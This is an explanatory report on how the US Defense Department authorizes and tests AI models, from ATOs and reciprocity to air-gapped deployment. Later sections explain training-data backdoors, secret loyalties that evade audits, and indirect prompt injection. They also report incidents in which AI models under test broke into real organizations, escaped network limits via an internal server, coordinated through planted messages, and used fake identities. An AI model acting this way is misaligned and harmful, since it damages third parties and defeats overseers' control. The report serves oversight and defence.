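The boundary matters most in the early steps because it determines what the signature will cover. The logistics command might put the chat screen, the servers it rents, the model and a database of reports inside the boundary, and leave the underlying cloud outside. Its staff would then rate the system by the harm a failure could do. A leak of secret reports would do serious harm, but a day without the model might do little if people could still read the reports.

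The ratings help determine which controls apply. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's technical standards, publishes a catalog of more than 1,000 of them. Several hundred apply to most military systems, according to Carroll. The system owner can adapt the list but must explain any deviation in the security plan, which goes to the authorizing official for approval.

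Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), the system that hosts an AI model needs an authorization to operate (ATO), while the model itself goes through a lighter review called Assess Only. The security team collects evidence about where the model came from, how its developer trained it, and the results of software scans and cybersecurity tests, then adds it to the host system's file. The review covers security threats such as tampering with training data or theft of the model. Tests of the model's behavior are separate. The guide does not make authorizing officials responsible for a model's performance, but it advises them to consider performance figures.

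This guide is mostly advice, and each part of the Department may carry out the underlying requirements in its own way. It also doesn't specify how much cybersecurity evidence about a model is enough. Two authorizing officials could therefore follow it for the same model and ask the developer for different things.

At the end of the review, the authorizing official receives the security plan, the assessor's report and a list of known weaknesses with plans for fixing them. The official can grant an authorization to operate (ATO), grant one with conditions, allow testing only, or refuse. If a scan finds a serious flaw that nobody can repair in time, the official may still approve the system, but must justify the decision in writing. An ATO can last up to three years, but a new version of the model can reopen parts of the review long before then.

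Contractors can carry out the assessment, but only government personnel can be authorizing officials. These officials can delegate some earlier approvals to a representative but must make the final decision themselves. The instruction also requires them to have expertise in the technology they approve. Their rank depends on what is at stake. For nuclear command and control systems, the authorizing official is the commander of US Strategic Command, who can delegate system-level duties.

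### Networks that carry intelligence

The process changes if the logistics command wants the model to read raw intelligence, which the government usually protects as Sensitive Compartmented Information to hide its sources and methods. The Department's chief information officer has no authority over this information. The chief information officer of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence holds that authority and delegates it to the intelligence agencies.

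A system with this data therefore needs an intelligence community ATO as well as the Department's own. Some military authorizing officials hold authority from both sides and can grant both, but they must follow two sets of instructions. Otherwise the program needs two signatures. Carroll found that the intelligence agencies can be faster because they have flatter organizations, a single process and shared computing services that programs must use. But they value different controls and want different paperwork, so a file that satisfied the military may not satisfy them. She expects programs to need both ATOs more often as commanders combine intelligence with other military data.

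Company claims about IL7 can be hard to interpret because a model could have the Department's approval to run on a Top Secret system and still lack permission to handle some of the intelligence that users there most want it to read.

### One model on three hosts

Two practices are supposed to avoid repeating all this work for each system. With inheritance, a system can rely on controls that its host already has, which leaves fewer to check. With reciprocity, an authorizing official accepts another office's assessment instead of repeating the checks.

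Suppose the logistics command wants to run the same model on cloud A, on cloud B, and on servers that the developer installs in a government data center. Both clouds have IL6 provisional authorizations. The table shows, in simplified form, what the command can inherit.

| Part of the system | Cloud A | Cloud B | Developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, guards and power | Inherited from the cloud | Inherited from the cloud | Inherited from the government site |
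| Physical servers and basic cloud software | Inherited from the cloud | Inherited from the cloud | New assessment |
| Operating systems and security updates | Partly inherited | Partly inherited | New assessment |
| User accounts, data access and activity logs | New assessment | New assessment | New assessment |
| Evidence about the model | Collected once | Reused after a check | Reused after a check |
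| Existing provisional authorization | Yes | Yes | None |
| New ATO | One | One | One |

The command needs three new authorizations to operate (ATOs), two of which rely on provisional authorizations that DISA signed earlier. The model does not need a separate ATO. The security evidence for the model should carry over between hosts if the version and settings are the same, but the security team still has to check how the model works on each host.

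The work behind each signature varies greatly depending on where the software runs. Carroll reports that shared services can cover more than 80 percent of the required controls when a company builds its software for a platform the government has already approved. If 400 controls applied, the command would have about 80 left to handle on such a platform, but most of the 400 on the developer's own servers. A plain cloud without such a platform probably falls in between.

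The number of new decisions depends partly on how the parties arrange the system. If the developer kept the servers in its own data center and sold access as a cloud service, DISA would also have to grant a provisional authorization, bringing the total to four. An authorizing official could also probably treat both clouds as one hybrid system and sign a single authorization.

Suppose a second command, with a different authorizing official, wants the same three systems for its own work. That would take up to three more ATOs. With reciprocity, the second official could read the first command's files, accept most of the test results and look closely only at the differences in users, data and mission. Without it, the second command would pay for the same tests again. Even with reciprocity, someone would still have to accept the risk on the second command's behalf.

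Adding a rival's model to a system that already has an ATO is easier. The Department of Defense guide advises that this typically will not require a new authorization if the security team reviews the model and finds no unacceptable risk, though the authorizing official has the final word. Putting the same vendor's model on a second host normally does require a new ATO. This difference favors competition among models inside one approved platform over competition among platforms. It also gives an advantage to firms such as Palantir, whose Foundry software is among the pre-approved platforms that Carroll lists.

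### The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct

In September 2025 the Department of War announced a new framework, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, and criticized the RMF for its static checklists and manual processes. Katie Arrington, then acting as chief information officer, had spent months promising to replace the RMF. The main idea of the new framework is to monitor a system continuously instead of checking it thoroughly once and relying on that result for up to three years.

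The new framework has five phases. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a one-page chart, matches them to the seven steps of the older framework.

| New phase | Older steps | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorize, select | Engineers and network defenders join the mission owner's team from the start |
| Build | Implement | The system starts sending data to monitoring tools |
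| Test | Assess | Automated test reports, and simulated attacks on high-risk systems |
| Onboard | Authorize | Network defenders check the most important controls and connect all or part of the system |
| Operations | Monitor | Live dashboards, with a watch officer who can disconnect a risky system |

For the logistics command, the largest change would come after approval. Under the new framework, defenders would see changes to its system as they happened and could cut it off, whereas under the older one the system could run for a long time on an assessment that no longer described it. The chart shows no authorizing official, even in the phase that corresponds to the authorize step. Federal law still allows only the government to accept risk, so an official will have to keep signing authorizations, but it is unclear how that official and the network defenders would divide the work.

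The phases come with ten principles, including automation, reciprocity and inheritance. The Department of Defense's *Strategic Tenets* defines each in about a sentence, which is too little for a program office to work from. On reciprocity, for example, it tells offices to accept each other's security assessments but gives no rule for when an authorizing official declines to accept one.

The older rules were still in place in mid-2026, although MeriTalk had reported at the launch that the construct "replaces the previous RMF". In July 2026 the Department of Defense chief information officer's policy library still listed the 2022 instruction and had no document on the new construct. In August the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office's *Pathway to AI Readiness*, a checklist for teams adopting AI, still referred them to the 2022 instruction. A team seeking an ATO in late 2026 was probably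 still following the seven steps, perhaps with some of the new monitoring added.

Some of the new construct's ideas had been in use for years. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, obtained a continuous authorization in 2018. The authorization covered how the unit built and tested software, so it could release updates without a new decision each time. In the spring of 2025 the U.S. Army's *Risk Management Framework Modernization* (2025) replaced several control assessments with one and expanded the Army's list of critical controls from 52 to 58. Both examples predate the new construct, so neither is evidence that it works.

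Shery Thomas, an information technology officer at Navy Installations Command, said the biggest hurdle was getting people to stop thinking in terms of "a three-year approval process" (quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*). Carroll thought it was too early to judge the results and that the construct best suited software that already fits neatly into approved clouds. She doubted it would do much for commercial products not designed for government security rules.

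### Delay and duplication

The CSET brief makes the most detailed recent argument that authorization is too slow. Carroll looked for government figures on how long an authorization to operate (ATO) takes, in total or at each stage, but found none, so she relied on official documents, testimony and the accounts of people who had been through the process. She illustrated the problems with an imagined program manager trying to field AI-enabled drones. Her sources are good evidence of where programs get stuck, but they cannot establish how long a typical program waits.

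Her most specific numbers come from a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects. Some took as long as 36 months, and more than half lost time waiting for login credentials or access to a document portal. Unclear or inaccessible requirements contributed to the delays in projects that took over a year. The sample is small and comes from one firm, and companies that hire outside help may have harder cases than most.

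Carroll's main finding is that much of the delay occurs before testing begins. A program must find an authorizing official with the right authority and enough time, and there is no central directory of these officials. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, with different forms and expectations. At least one program run by the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, faced a backlog of more than a year. Programs respond with "authorizing official shopping", looking for anyone willing to take them on. Some look for an official who will demand less, so a shortage of officials can weaken security as well as cause delays.

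She also blames incentives. An official who approves a system that hackers later break into may face consequences, but one who asks for another document rarely answers for the delay. A former intelligence officer described fixes for known software problems that sat waiting for approval, and believed the software had caused civilian deaths. This is one person's judgment about events Carroll does not identify, so it is better evidence of how strongly practitioners feel than of how often delay kills people. An Amazon employee said the time it takes to get approval can keep newer and more secure versions of Amazon's services out of its secret and top-secret cloud regions.

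Reciprocity should help, but officials have often failed to use it. The DoD Office of Inspector General's 2021 *Audit of the DoD's Use of Cybersecurity Reciprocity* found that two of the four organizations it examined, Transportation Command and the Defense Health Agency, reused earlier security work. The Defense Logistics Agency and the Defense Human Resources Activity did not, and the logistics agency had not made its files available in the Department's shared system either. Department of Defense leaders later told staff in a memo that they expected reuse of tests to be normal practice. Yet Carroll found in 2026 that access to the files was so restricted that officials sometimes did not know a reusable assessment existed.

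Congress has started to address the delays through Section 1521 of the defense policy law for fiscal year 2026, which requires department-wide deadlines for authorization, an appeals process for stalled cases, written reasons for delays and biannual reports to lawmakers. It is the first reform that gives authorizing officials a reason to fear being slow. It does not apply to the intelligence community's officials, so a program that needs both kinds of ATO could get a prompt decision from the Defense Department and still have to wait for the intelligence community's.

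The criticism applies more to some of the eight companies in the May 2026 announcement than to others. Amazon and Microsoft already know the officials and have authorized clouds. A newcomer such as Reflection is closer to the company Carroll has in mind, unless it uses someone else's platform. A supplier that advertises an approval in days has usually done most of the work beforehand. Slow first approvals therefore tend to protect established suppliers from competition, which is a problem for a Department that says it wants more vendors.

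Carroll proposes that the Department publish its most important controls and the responsibilities of each authorizing official. She would also let an ATO from any official in the military or the intelligence agencies count everywhere, with exceptions for systems such as nuclear command and control, and use AI to run continuous simulated attacks on approved systems. If ATOs were shared this widely, one careless approval would spread across the military. Continuous attacks might catch such mistakes, but Carroll acknowledges that AI testers can be inaccurate and that people may trust them too much. The proposal depends on having good testing in place before the Department relaxes the repeated reviews.

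### Microsoft's digital escorts

A case from 2025 supports the opposite complaint, that the process lets serious risks through. ProPublica reported that for nearly a decade Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. Because only US citizens with security clearances may access the Department's most sensitive data, Microsoft used cleared US workers, called "digital escorts", to supervise the engineers. According to The Japan Times (2025), Microsoft hired the escorts through subcontractors, and they often lacked the skills to judge whether the engineers' work was a security threat.

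The case shows that a cloud could keep its authorization for years under an arrangement that the defense secretary condemned as soon as he read about it. The systems held sensitive but unclassified data, at IL4 and IL5, so the case does not show that foreign engineers worked on a classified network. No one has shown publicly that the engineers stole data or planted malicious code.

Since 2011, cloud companies selling to the government had been required to explain how they would screen people who worked with federal data. ProPublica obtained the security plan Microsoft had given the Department and found no mention of the company's operations in China or of foreign engineers. Microsoft has repeatedly said that it disclosed the arrangement to the government. Even if it did so elsewhere, the plan is one of the main documents reviewers use, and this one omitted information they needed.

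This complicates the dispute over speed. Carroll argues that assessors without the right skills produce "compliance theater", in which they complete the checklist without understanding the risk. The Microsoft case fits that description well. A longer review of the same documents would probably not have found the engineers in China, but a reviewer who asked who did the maintenance and checked the answer against access records might have found them quickly. The case is therefore a good argument for more probing checks, but a weak one for keeping every existing step.

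Microsoft promised in July 2025 to stop using China-based engineers on the Pentagon's cloud systems, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a two-week review of the Department's cloud contracts. Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the Department's systems, according to ProPublica. He later opened an investigation into whether the engineers had "put anything in the code that we didn't know about" and required an outside audit of the escort program. ProPublica said it was unclear who would carry out the audit.

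In September 2025 the Department banned cloud providers from using China-based personnel and required them to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). The ban is narrower than Hegseth's statement because it still allows engineers in other countries. Congress later put a ban into law, ProPublica reported, so a future defense secretary could not simply drop it. The record-keeping duty may prove more useful than the ban, because it gives reviewers something to check besides the provider's own description of its staff.

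## Testing the AI model itself

A system can receive its authorization to operate (ATO) while the AI model inside it is unreliable or unsafe. The controls in the Risk Management Framework mostly concern who can log in, how the system encrypts and records data, and how quickly its owner repairs known software flaws. A model's faults lie in its weights, which are numbers that nobody writes by hand, so an assessor can't read them for errors as a programmer might read ordinary code.

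Even if the logistics command in the previous section encrypts every secret report and logs every question its staff ask, the model could misstate the fuel stocks in one report out of fifty without any security control failing. The Assess Only review would probably miss these errors too, since it concentrates on tampering and theft.

The faults that matter most on a classified network are behavior that someone planted during training, instructions hidden in documents, leaks between users with different access rights, and ordinary mistakes.

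### Behavior planted during training

Developers train language models on large collections of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker who gets malicious text into the collection may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Isolating the network doesn't prevent this, because the backdoor is already in the weights when the model arrives.

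In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how much malicious text an attacker would need to backdoor a model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model had seen over 20 times more data than the smallest, as two of the researchers noted (Davies and Gal, 2025). The poisoned text made up 0.00016 percent of the training data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

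The experiment shows that an assessor can't treat the size of a model's training data as protection, but not that 250 web pages could make a military model misreport an enemy's ships. Anthropic, which took part in the study, acknowledged that the backdoors were simple and triggered low-stakes behavior. Frontier models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters.

Planted behaviors are harder to find than to plant. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained models of up to 32 billion parameters to secretly serve a particular party's interests. They then tried to detect the loyalty with five black-box techniques, which rely only on a model's answers. Even when the auditors knew the condition that activated the loyalty, the techniques never detected it unless the auditors also knew whom the model served. An automated auditing program that held long conversations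 with the models couldn't tell them from clean ones either.

Tests on models with more obvious faults have gone better. *AuditBench* (2026) measured how often an AI investigator identified a model's hidden behavior when given various tools. In one group of models, tools that read the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. In another group they made almost no difference, and the most successful tools worked through conversation alone. Some of the hidden behaviors, such as flattery and self-promotion, show up in ordinary replies. A foreign intelligence service would presumably choose a behavior that doesn't, so the secret loyalty experiment is the better guide for a military assessor.

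Access to the weights allows other kinds of tests. Microsoft's backdoor scanner, which needs the model's files, flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). If the scanner worked equally well on frontier models, a clean result would cut the odds of poisoning to about an eighth. But the largest model in the trial had 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner with a 20 percent false alarm rate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them.

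Another approach is to retrain a small part of a model and watch what changes. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers did this with a small, fixed set of examples and exposed hidden behaviors without knowing their triggers. They had not yet compared the method with other ways of auditing models. An assessor with only chat access to a model can't use it.

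An assessor at the Department can't certify that a model has no backdoor. An assessor who has the weights can run several imperfect checks. If the assessor has only chat access, a good score on a test set is almost no evidence about behavior that the test questions never trigger. The assessor may learn more by asking the developer where the training data came from and who could alter it.

### Instructions hidden in documents

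Language models receive the user's request and any accompanying documents as one stream of text, and they can't reliably tell the two apart. Someone who writes a document can therefore include instructions for the model, a technique called indirect prompt injection. The model may then follow these instructions instead of the user's.

This fault is a problem for intelligence analysts because they spend much of their time reading what adversaries write. Captured files, foreign emails and web pages enter classified networks through approved gateways. A gateway's virus scan may not flag a sentence in plain English.

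*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, describes a system that tests for this fault by continuously attacking past, current and future versions of Gemini and adapting its techniques as it goes. Hansen (2025), a Google executive, told a House hearing that the company also trained Gemini on realistic examples of such attacks. He recommended several layers of protection, including checks on the model's inputs and outputs, and said the work never ends.

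A useful measure for assessors is how often planted instructions succeed against the whole system, including its filters and tools. The harm depends on what the model can do. A model that only writes summaries can produce a misleading one, while a model that can send messages or change records could do much more damage. Security reviewers can't remove the vulnerability, but they can reduce the harm by limiting the model's tools, which is an ordinary access control.

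### Leaks between users

An assistant that serves many users can break down the divisions between compartments in two ways.

One way a model can reveal restricted information is through the documents that the system fetches to answer a question. If the search tool checks each user's permissions, the model receives only what that user could open. If the tool has broader access than the user, the model may pass on material the user isn't allowed to see. Hidden instructions can make this worse. Noma, a security company, found that they could expose corporate data through Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for businesses. SecurityWeek reported that Google confirmed the finding and fixed the flaw.

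A model can also leak secrets through its weights. Refining a model for intelligence work, as the four developers agreed to do in 2025, can leave traces of secret reports in the weights if the training material includes them. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute warned in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that unapproved people could extract such data just by observing the model's answers. Access controls don't prevent this because the weights have no separate permissions for each fact. To test for leaks, an assessor can place harmless marker facts in the training material and see whether a tester without access can get them out. The safest remedy is a separate copy of the model for each compartment, but this adds more installations to test and maintain.

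### Mistakes on military tasks

A model can also make mistakes, such as inventing a source, confusing two units with similar names or missing the one sentence in a report that matters. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that officers might use the models for intelligence analysis and operational plans, where errors would have serious consequences. Khlaaf also worried about routine office work, since small errors there can build up and reach people making decisions about the use of force.

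Khlaaf argued in 2025 that the four developers' models would probably fall short of the usual defense standards for critical systems. Developers have since replaced those models, so her judgment is weak evidence about current models' error rates. Her argument that public benchmark results don't establish fitness for a military task still applies. A test for the logistics command would need real or realistic secret reports, answers written by experienced staff, and a way to distinguish harmless errors from those that could send fuel to the wrong port.

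The test set would need to be large. If a model answers 200 questions without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, by a standard statistical rule. At that rate, a command that asked 1,000 questions a day might see 15 serious errors a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 questions without a serious error, and a person with a clearance has to check many of the answers.

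### Who tests the models

In January 2025, the Chief Digital and AI Office reported on a trial it had run in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts compared three language models on summarizing medical notes and giving medical advice. They recorded over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. The trial used military doctors' knowledge to judge a military use, which no developer could easily have done alone.

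The office was much less open about the four developers it hired that summer. When DefenseScoop asked whether and how it had vetted their models before the awards, an official replied that the Department would assess risks "as part of the prototyping effort" and declined to say more. That wording suggests most of the assessment would come after the awards. This is defensible for a prototype, which the Department buys partly to find out whether it works. But OpenAI later moved onto classified networks under the same agreement, and there is no public account of the tests the Department ran in between.

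Shanahan thought the office had missed an easy opportunity to say that it would work with the companies on testing. He said operational use would require both the companies' test results and the government's ability to run its own tests. Khlaaf noted that evaluations usually take much longer than the Department took to make the awards, and that the Pentagon had recently halved its independent test office.

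The record is only slightly better for ChatGPT on the unclassified GenAI.mil website. Tucker reported months of security testing before the launch, but according to Vincent, the result in the Department's releases was clearance at IL5, which covers the hosting service and not the model. Officials have not published how often ChatGPT gets military questions wrong or follows instructions hidden in an uploaded file, though they may have run such tests without announcing them. The Department's guide to AI cybersecurity risk also sets no pass mark for a model.

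Outside the Pentagon, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models for national security risks. In May 2026 the department announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their public release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The announcement later disappeared from the department's website, according to Fortune (2026). The center mainly tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, so a model that does well could still be poor at summarizing secret reports.

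Testing for some of these risks requires classified information. In 2024 the center's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, set up a task force with the Defense and Energy departments to test models on subjects such as nuclear science and military capabilities. Also in 2024, Anthropic said the Energy Department's nuclear security agency had tested Claude in a Top Secret environment. The government has published little about classified test results, so outsiders can't tell whether the people who sign ATOs receive them.

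The developers therefore do most of the testing that the public can see. Asked about its work for the Pentagon, Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it did "rigorous safety testing" and pointed to public rankings in which Claude did well. It said it did not share its model weights. OpenAI, Google and xAI didn't respond. Shanahan said access to the weights would let the government do much more than it could with the model alone, and the experiments on planted behavior support his view.

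### Models that entered real companies' systems

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into outside organizations' computers while testers were measuring their hacking skills. All four developers used the same testing firm, Irregular. In its exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve hidden text. The test systems were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration mistake left them connected.

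Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a statement from OpenAI (2026) describe the cases involving their models. CTV News carried Meta's account, and Sabin (2026) reported Google's in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

| Developer | What its models did | The developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four incidents, in one of which a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed | At first mainly an operational failure; later also reckless behavior by the models |
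| OpenAI | Exploited a weakness in a real website and used credentials found there | The model mistook the site for part of the exercise |
| Meta | Exploited a weakness in another company's service | The testing firm's configuration mistake |
| Google | Entered three companies' systems, once by guessing passwords | The model stopped when it realized the targets were real |

Anthropic's explanation changed as it investigated. As of July, it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. The prompts had told Claude it had no internet access, and the company thought it was arguably reasonable for the models to treat real systems as part of a simulation. The two affected organizations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

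By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident, searched about 481 million records for others, and concluded that the models had also behaved badly. Its researchers replayed parts of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious package, varying the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The models described the scenario as a simulation, so these rates may not predict behavior on real systems.

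Anthropic also said that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct this serious. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. An official relying on its test results in the spring would have had no reason to expect the problem. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, is investigating the incidents under an agreement that gives it access to Anthropic's records and staff.

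Google was slower to report. Its incidents happened in May and Irregular told the company about them in late July, but Google confirmed them only in September, after the press had found out. It has not said which Gemini model was involved, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). The Pentagon runs Gemini and would want to know, though Google may have told the Department privately.

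These cases have limited relevance to a staff officer who uses a chatbot to summarize reports, because the testers had told the models to attack something and had switched off safeguards that normally block such work. Anthropic thinks the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. A military cyber unit's use would be closer to the test conditions, since the unit might want a model with few restrictions to attack a network. The military also runs exercises with fictional enemies on the networks it uses for real operations, so a model there could easily encounter conflicting evidence about what is real.

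A secret network has no route to the public internet, so a model there couldn't have reached these companies. It could still reach other systems on the same network if its operators had given it tools, such as the ability to run commands. A model can also extend its reach, as OpenAI's models did in a separate incident in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were working in test environments without internet access but could use an internal server to install software. They found a way to make that server send requests to the internet for them, left messages there for one another, and went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

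OpenAI's barrier was software on a network connected to the internet, which is weaker than the separation around a classified network. But classified networks also have shared servers and gateways that many systems trust. OpenAI staff noticed some of the activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what it meant. An assessor who approves an AI agent for a secret network should therefore test every service the agent can reach and find out who will read the logs.

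Government testers can make similar mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models internet access on purpose and ran a hacking exercise 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of the runs. One agent created fake identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring caught the activity, and its staff contained it within about an hour. The institute now plans to monitor tests as they run. The Pentagon would need to do the same, especially if it tests models on a network that also carries real work.

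In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures at the time, and that lawmakers criticized its approach as "ad-hoc". The Pentagon's authorizing officials could see secret measures, but outside experts could not check them.

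### Testing several vendors at once

Adding vendors means more tests to run but almost no extra work writing test questions. Suppose the Department wants four models, each for three tasks. It needs three sets of questions, the same number as for one model. But if each developer releases four new versions a year, and each version is tested on all three tasks, the Department has 48 rounds of testing a year, compared with 12 for one vendor. Computers can run the questions cheaply, but cleared experts who can judge the answers are scarce, and they would have four times as many answers to review.

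Attack testing, or red teaming, is harder to share because an attack that fails against one model may succeed against another. A change outside the weights can also invalidate earlier results. Khlaaf pointed out that Grok praised Hitler in July 2025 after xAI changed the model's standing instructions. Testing the weights a week earlier would not have predicted this.

Access to the weights would vary by supplier. Government testers could scan and retrain Reflection's open models. Developers that keep their weights private may only let testers prompt the model, or may run deeper tests themselves and report the results. As a result, the Department could have the most information about its least-used models. It could make equal access a condition of each agreement, and having several suppliers makes that condition easier to enforce.

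The main benefit of accrediting several vendors is that the Department can compare their models. A score of 94 percent is hard to interpret on its own, but if three other models score 98 percent on the same questions, the Department knows a higher score is achievable. Comparison also helps in daily use. If two models each make mistakes on 5 percent of questions and the mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about one question in 400, so staff could catch most errors by checking the answers on which the models disagree.

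Models from different vendors are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Developers train on much of the same public text, so a false claim or a poisoned page could reach several models. They also share testers. A configuration mistake at one tester, Irregular, affected models from four companies, and a gap in its exercises could do the same. The Department would benefit more from having several vendors if different teams tested their models, using questions that none of the developers had seen.

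## Installing and updating models on isolated networks

When a developer improves its public chatbot, it replaces the model on its own servers, and users may have the new version the same day. On an isolated network, someone has to bring the new version in, and a government official has to accept it. The amount of work depends on whether the model runs in a cloud company's secret region, behind an integrator's product, or on a self-contained machine in a government facility.

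### In a cloud company's secret region

Amazon and Microsoft operate data centers for classified work that have no internet connection. An AI developer gives the cloud company a copy of its model, which the company loads onto servers there so that local programs can send it questions. Microsoft did this for US intelligence agencies in May 2024. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reported a senior executive's claim that no major language model had run fully separated from the internet before.

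The model's weights are on the cloud company's hardware. The Pentagon doesn't need its own copy to use the model, so a developer that won't share its weights with the government can still sell the Pentagon access. The command that uses the model would normally keep the record of its staff's questions, while the cloud company's cleared staff see technical records such as errors and server load.

The developer sees very little of how the military uses its model. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told a court that the company could not read the prompts or other data that military users entered, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a special version of Anthropic's model, which records a risk score for prompts. Neither side disputed that Anthropic can't see those scores either, according to the U.S.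 District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

To update the model, the developer sends the new version to the cloud company, whose staff move the files into the region through a controlled gateway or on inspected media. Ramasamy said Anthropic could update Claude only if the government and its cloud provider, Amazon, approved. Most of the delay comes from people checking the new version, because copying the files is quick. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, which a drive that copies 200 megabytes a second can transfer in less than an hour and a half.

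### Behind an integrator's product

In the best-known example of this arrangement, Claude also ran in a cloud region, a controlled part of Amazon's Top Secret cloud, and Pentagon staff reached it through Palantir software such as Maven, according to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov through partners' platforms since March 2025, according to the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

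An integrator's software can send a user's question and the relevant documents to the model and display the reply, so the integrator doesn't need to hold the weights. With an open model, such as one of Reflection's, the integrator could run a copy itself.

The integrator's software handles every question and answer, so it can keep the fullest logs, including which documents it fetched and what the analyst did with the reply. An official investigating a bad answer may therefore need the integrator's logs as well as the cloud company's. Cleared engineers who maintain the software may be able to read some of the integrator's logs.

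After the cloud company installs a new version of the model, the integrator must also connect its software to it and check that everything still works. For instance, if the new model writes map coordinates in a different format, the map that displays them may fail. This arrangement lets users get a newer model without learning a new tool.

### On an appliance in a government facility

Google sells a version of its cloud, Google Distributed Cloud, that runs on hardware at the customer's site without an internet connection, and a smaller, transportable appliance. Palmer (2025), a Google vice president, announced in May that both had received IL6 authorization. The US Air Force worked with Google and the contractor General Dynamics Information Technology to deploy the appliance, which Kobuke of Google describes as rugged equipment for small teams with poor communications or none. Google Cloud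 says customers can use its Gemini models on these systems.

The government has physical custody of the machine and the model weights on it. Its staff may still be unable to open the weight files, because a supplier can encrypt them so that only its own software can read them. The logs stay with the site's administrators, so the supplier learns about a fault only if someone reports it.

Updates are hardest to manage on this equipment because staff may have to carry them to each machine. A force with 20 appliances must install each update 20 times, and some units will run an older version than others until it finishes. A newer model may also need more computing power than a machine has. Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips* reports that 2026 negotiations about putting Gemini into classified settings covered extra racks of AI chips for Google's isolated cloud.

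The Department has not published the terms of these installations. The table shows the likely division of responsibilities, which a contract could change.

| | Cloud secret region | Integrator's product | Government-site appliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | Cloud company | Usually the cloud company that hosts the model | Government has the machine, but the supplier may lock the files |
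| Who can see the logs | Using command; cloud staff see technical records | Using command and some cleared integrator staff | Site administrators |
| How an update enters | Cloud staff bring it in with government approval | Cloud staff bring it in, then the integrator connects and tests it | Staff carry it to each machine |

### Why updates strain authorization

An authorization covers a system as its owner described it. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists the components of its isolated cloud that the IL6 provisional authorization covers. A service that isn't on the list has no IL6 approval, even if it runs on the same hardware.

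Cloud companies add models to approved services in batches. On 25 June 2026, Amazon announced IL4 and IL5 approval for several OpenAI and NVIDIA models in Bedrock, its service for renting other companies' models (AWS, *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Users could then call the new models through a service they already had.

A new version of a model is a bigger change than most software updates. Programmers can list the lines they changed in ordinary software, but training a new version of a model may change every weight, and nobody can tell from the weights how the model's behavior changed. Release notes can include test scores and new features, but not every question the model now answers differently. So even when a new version needs no new authorization to operate (ATO), the security team has to review it and can't rely on the results of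 behavioral tests on the old version.

A developer may also have to adapt the public version of a model before it suits government work, and the adapted model needs its own tests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government on a fix, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

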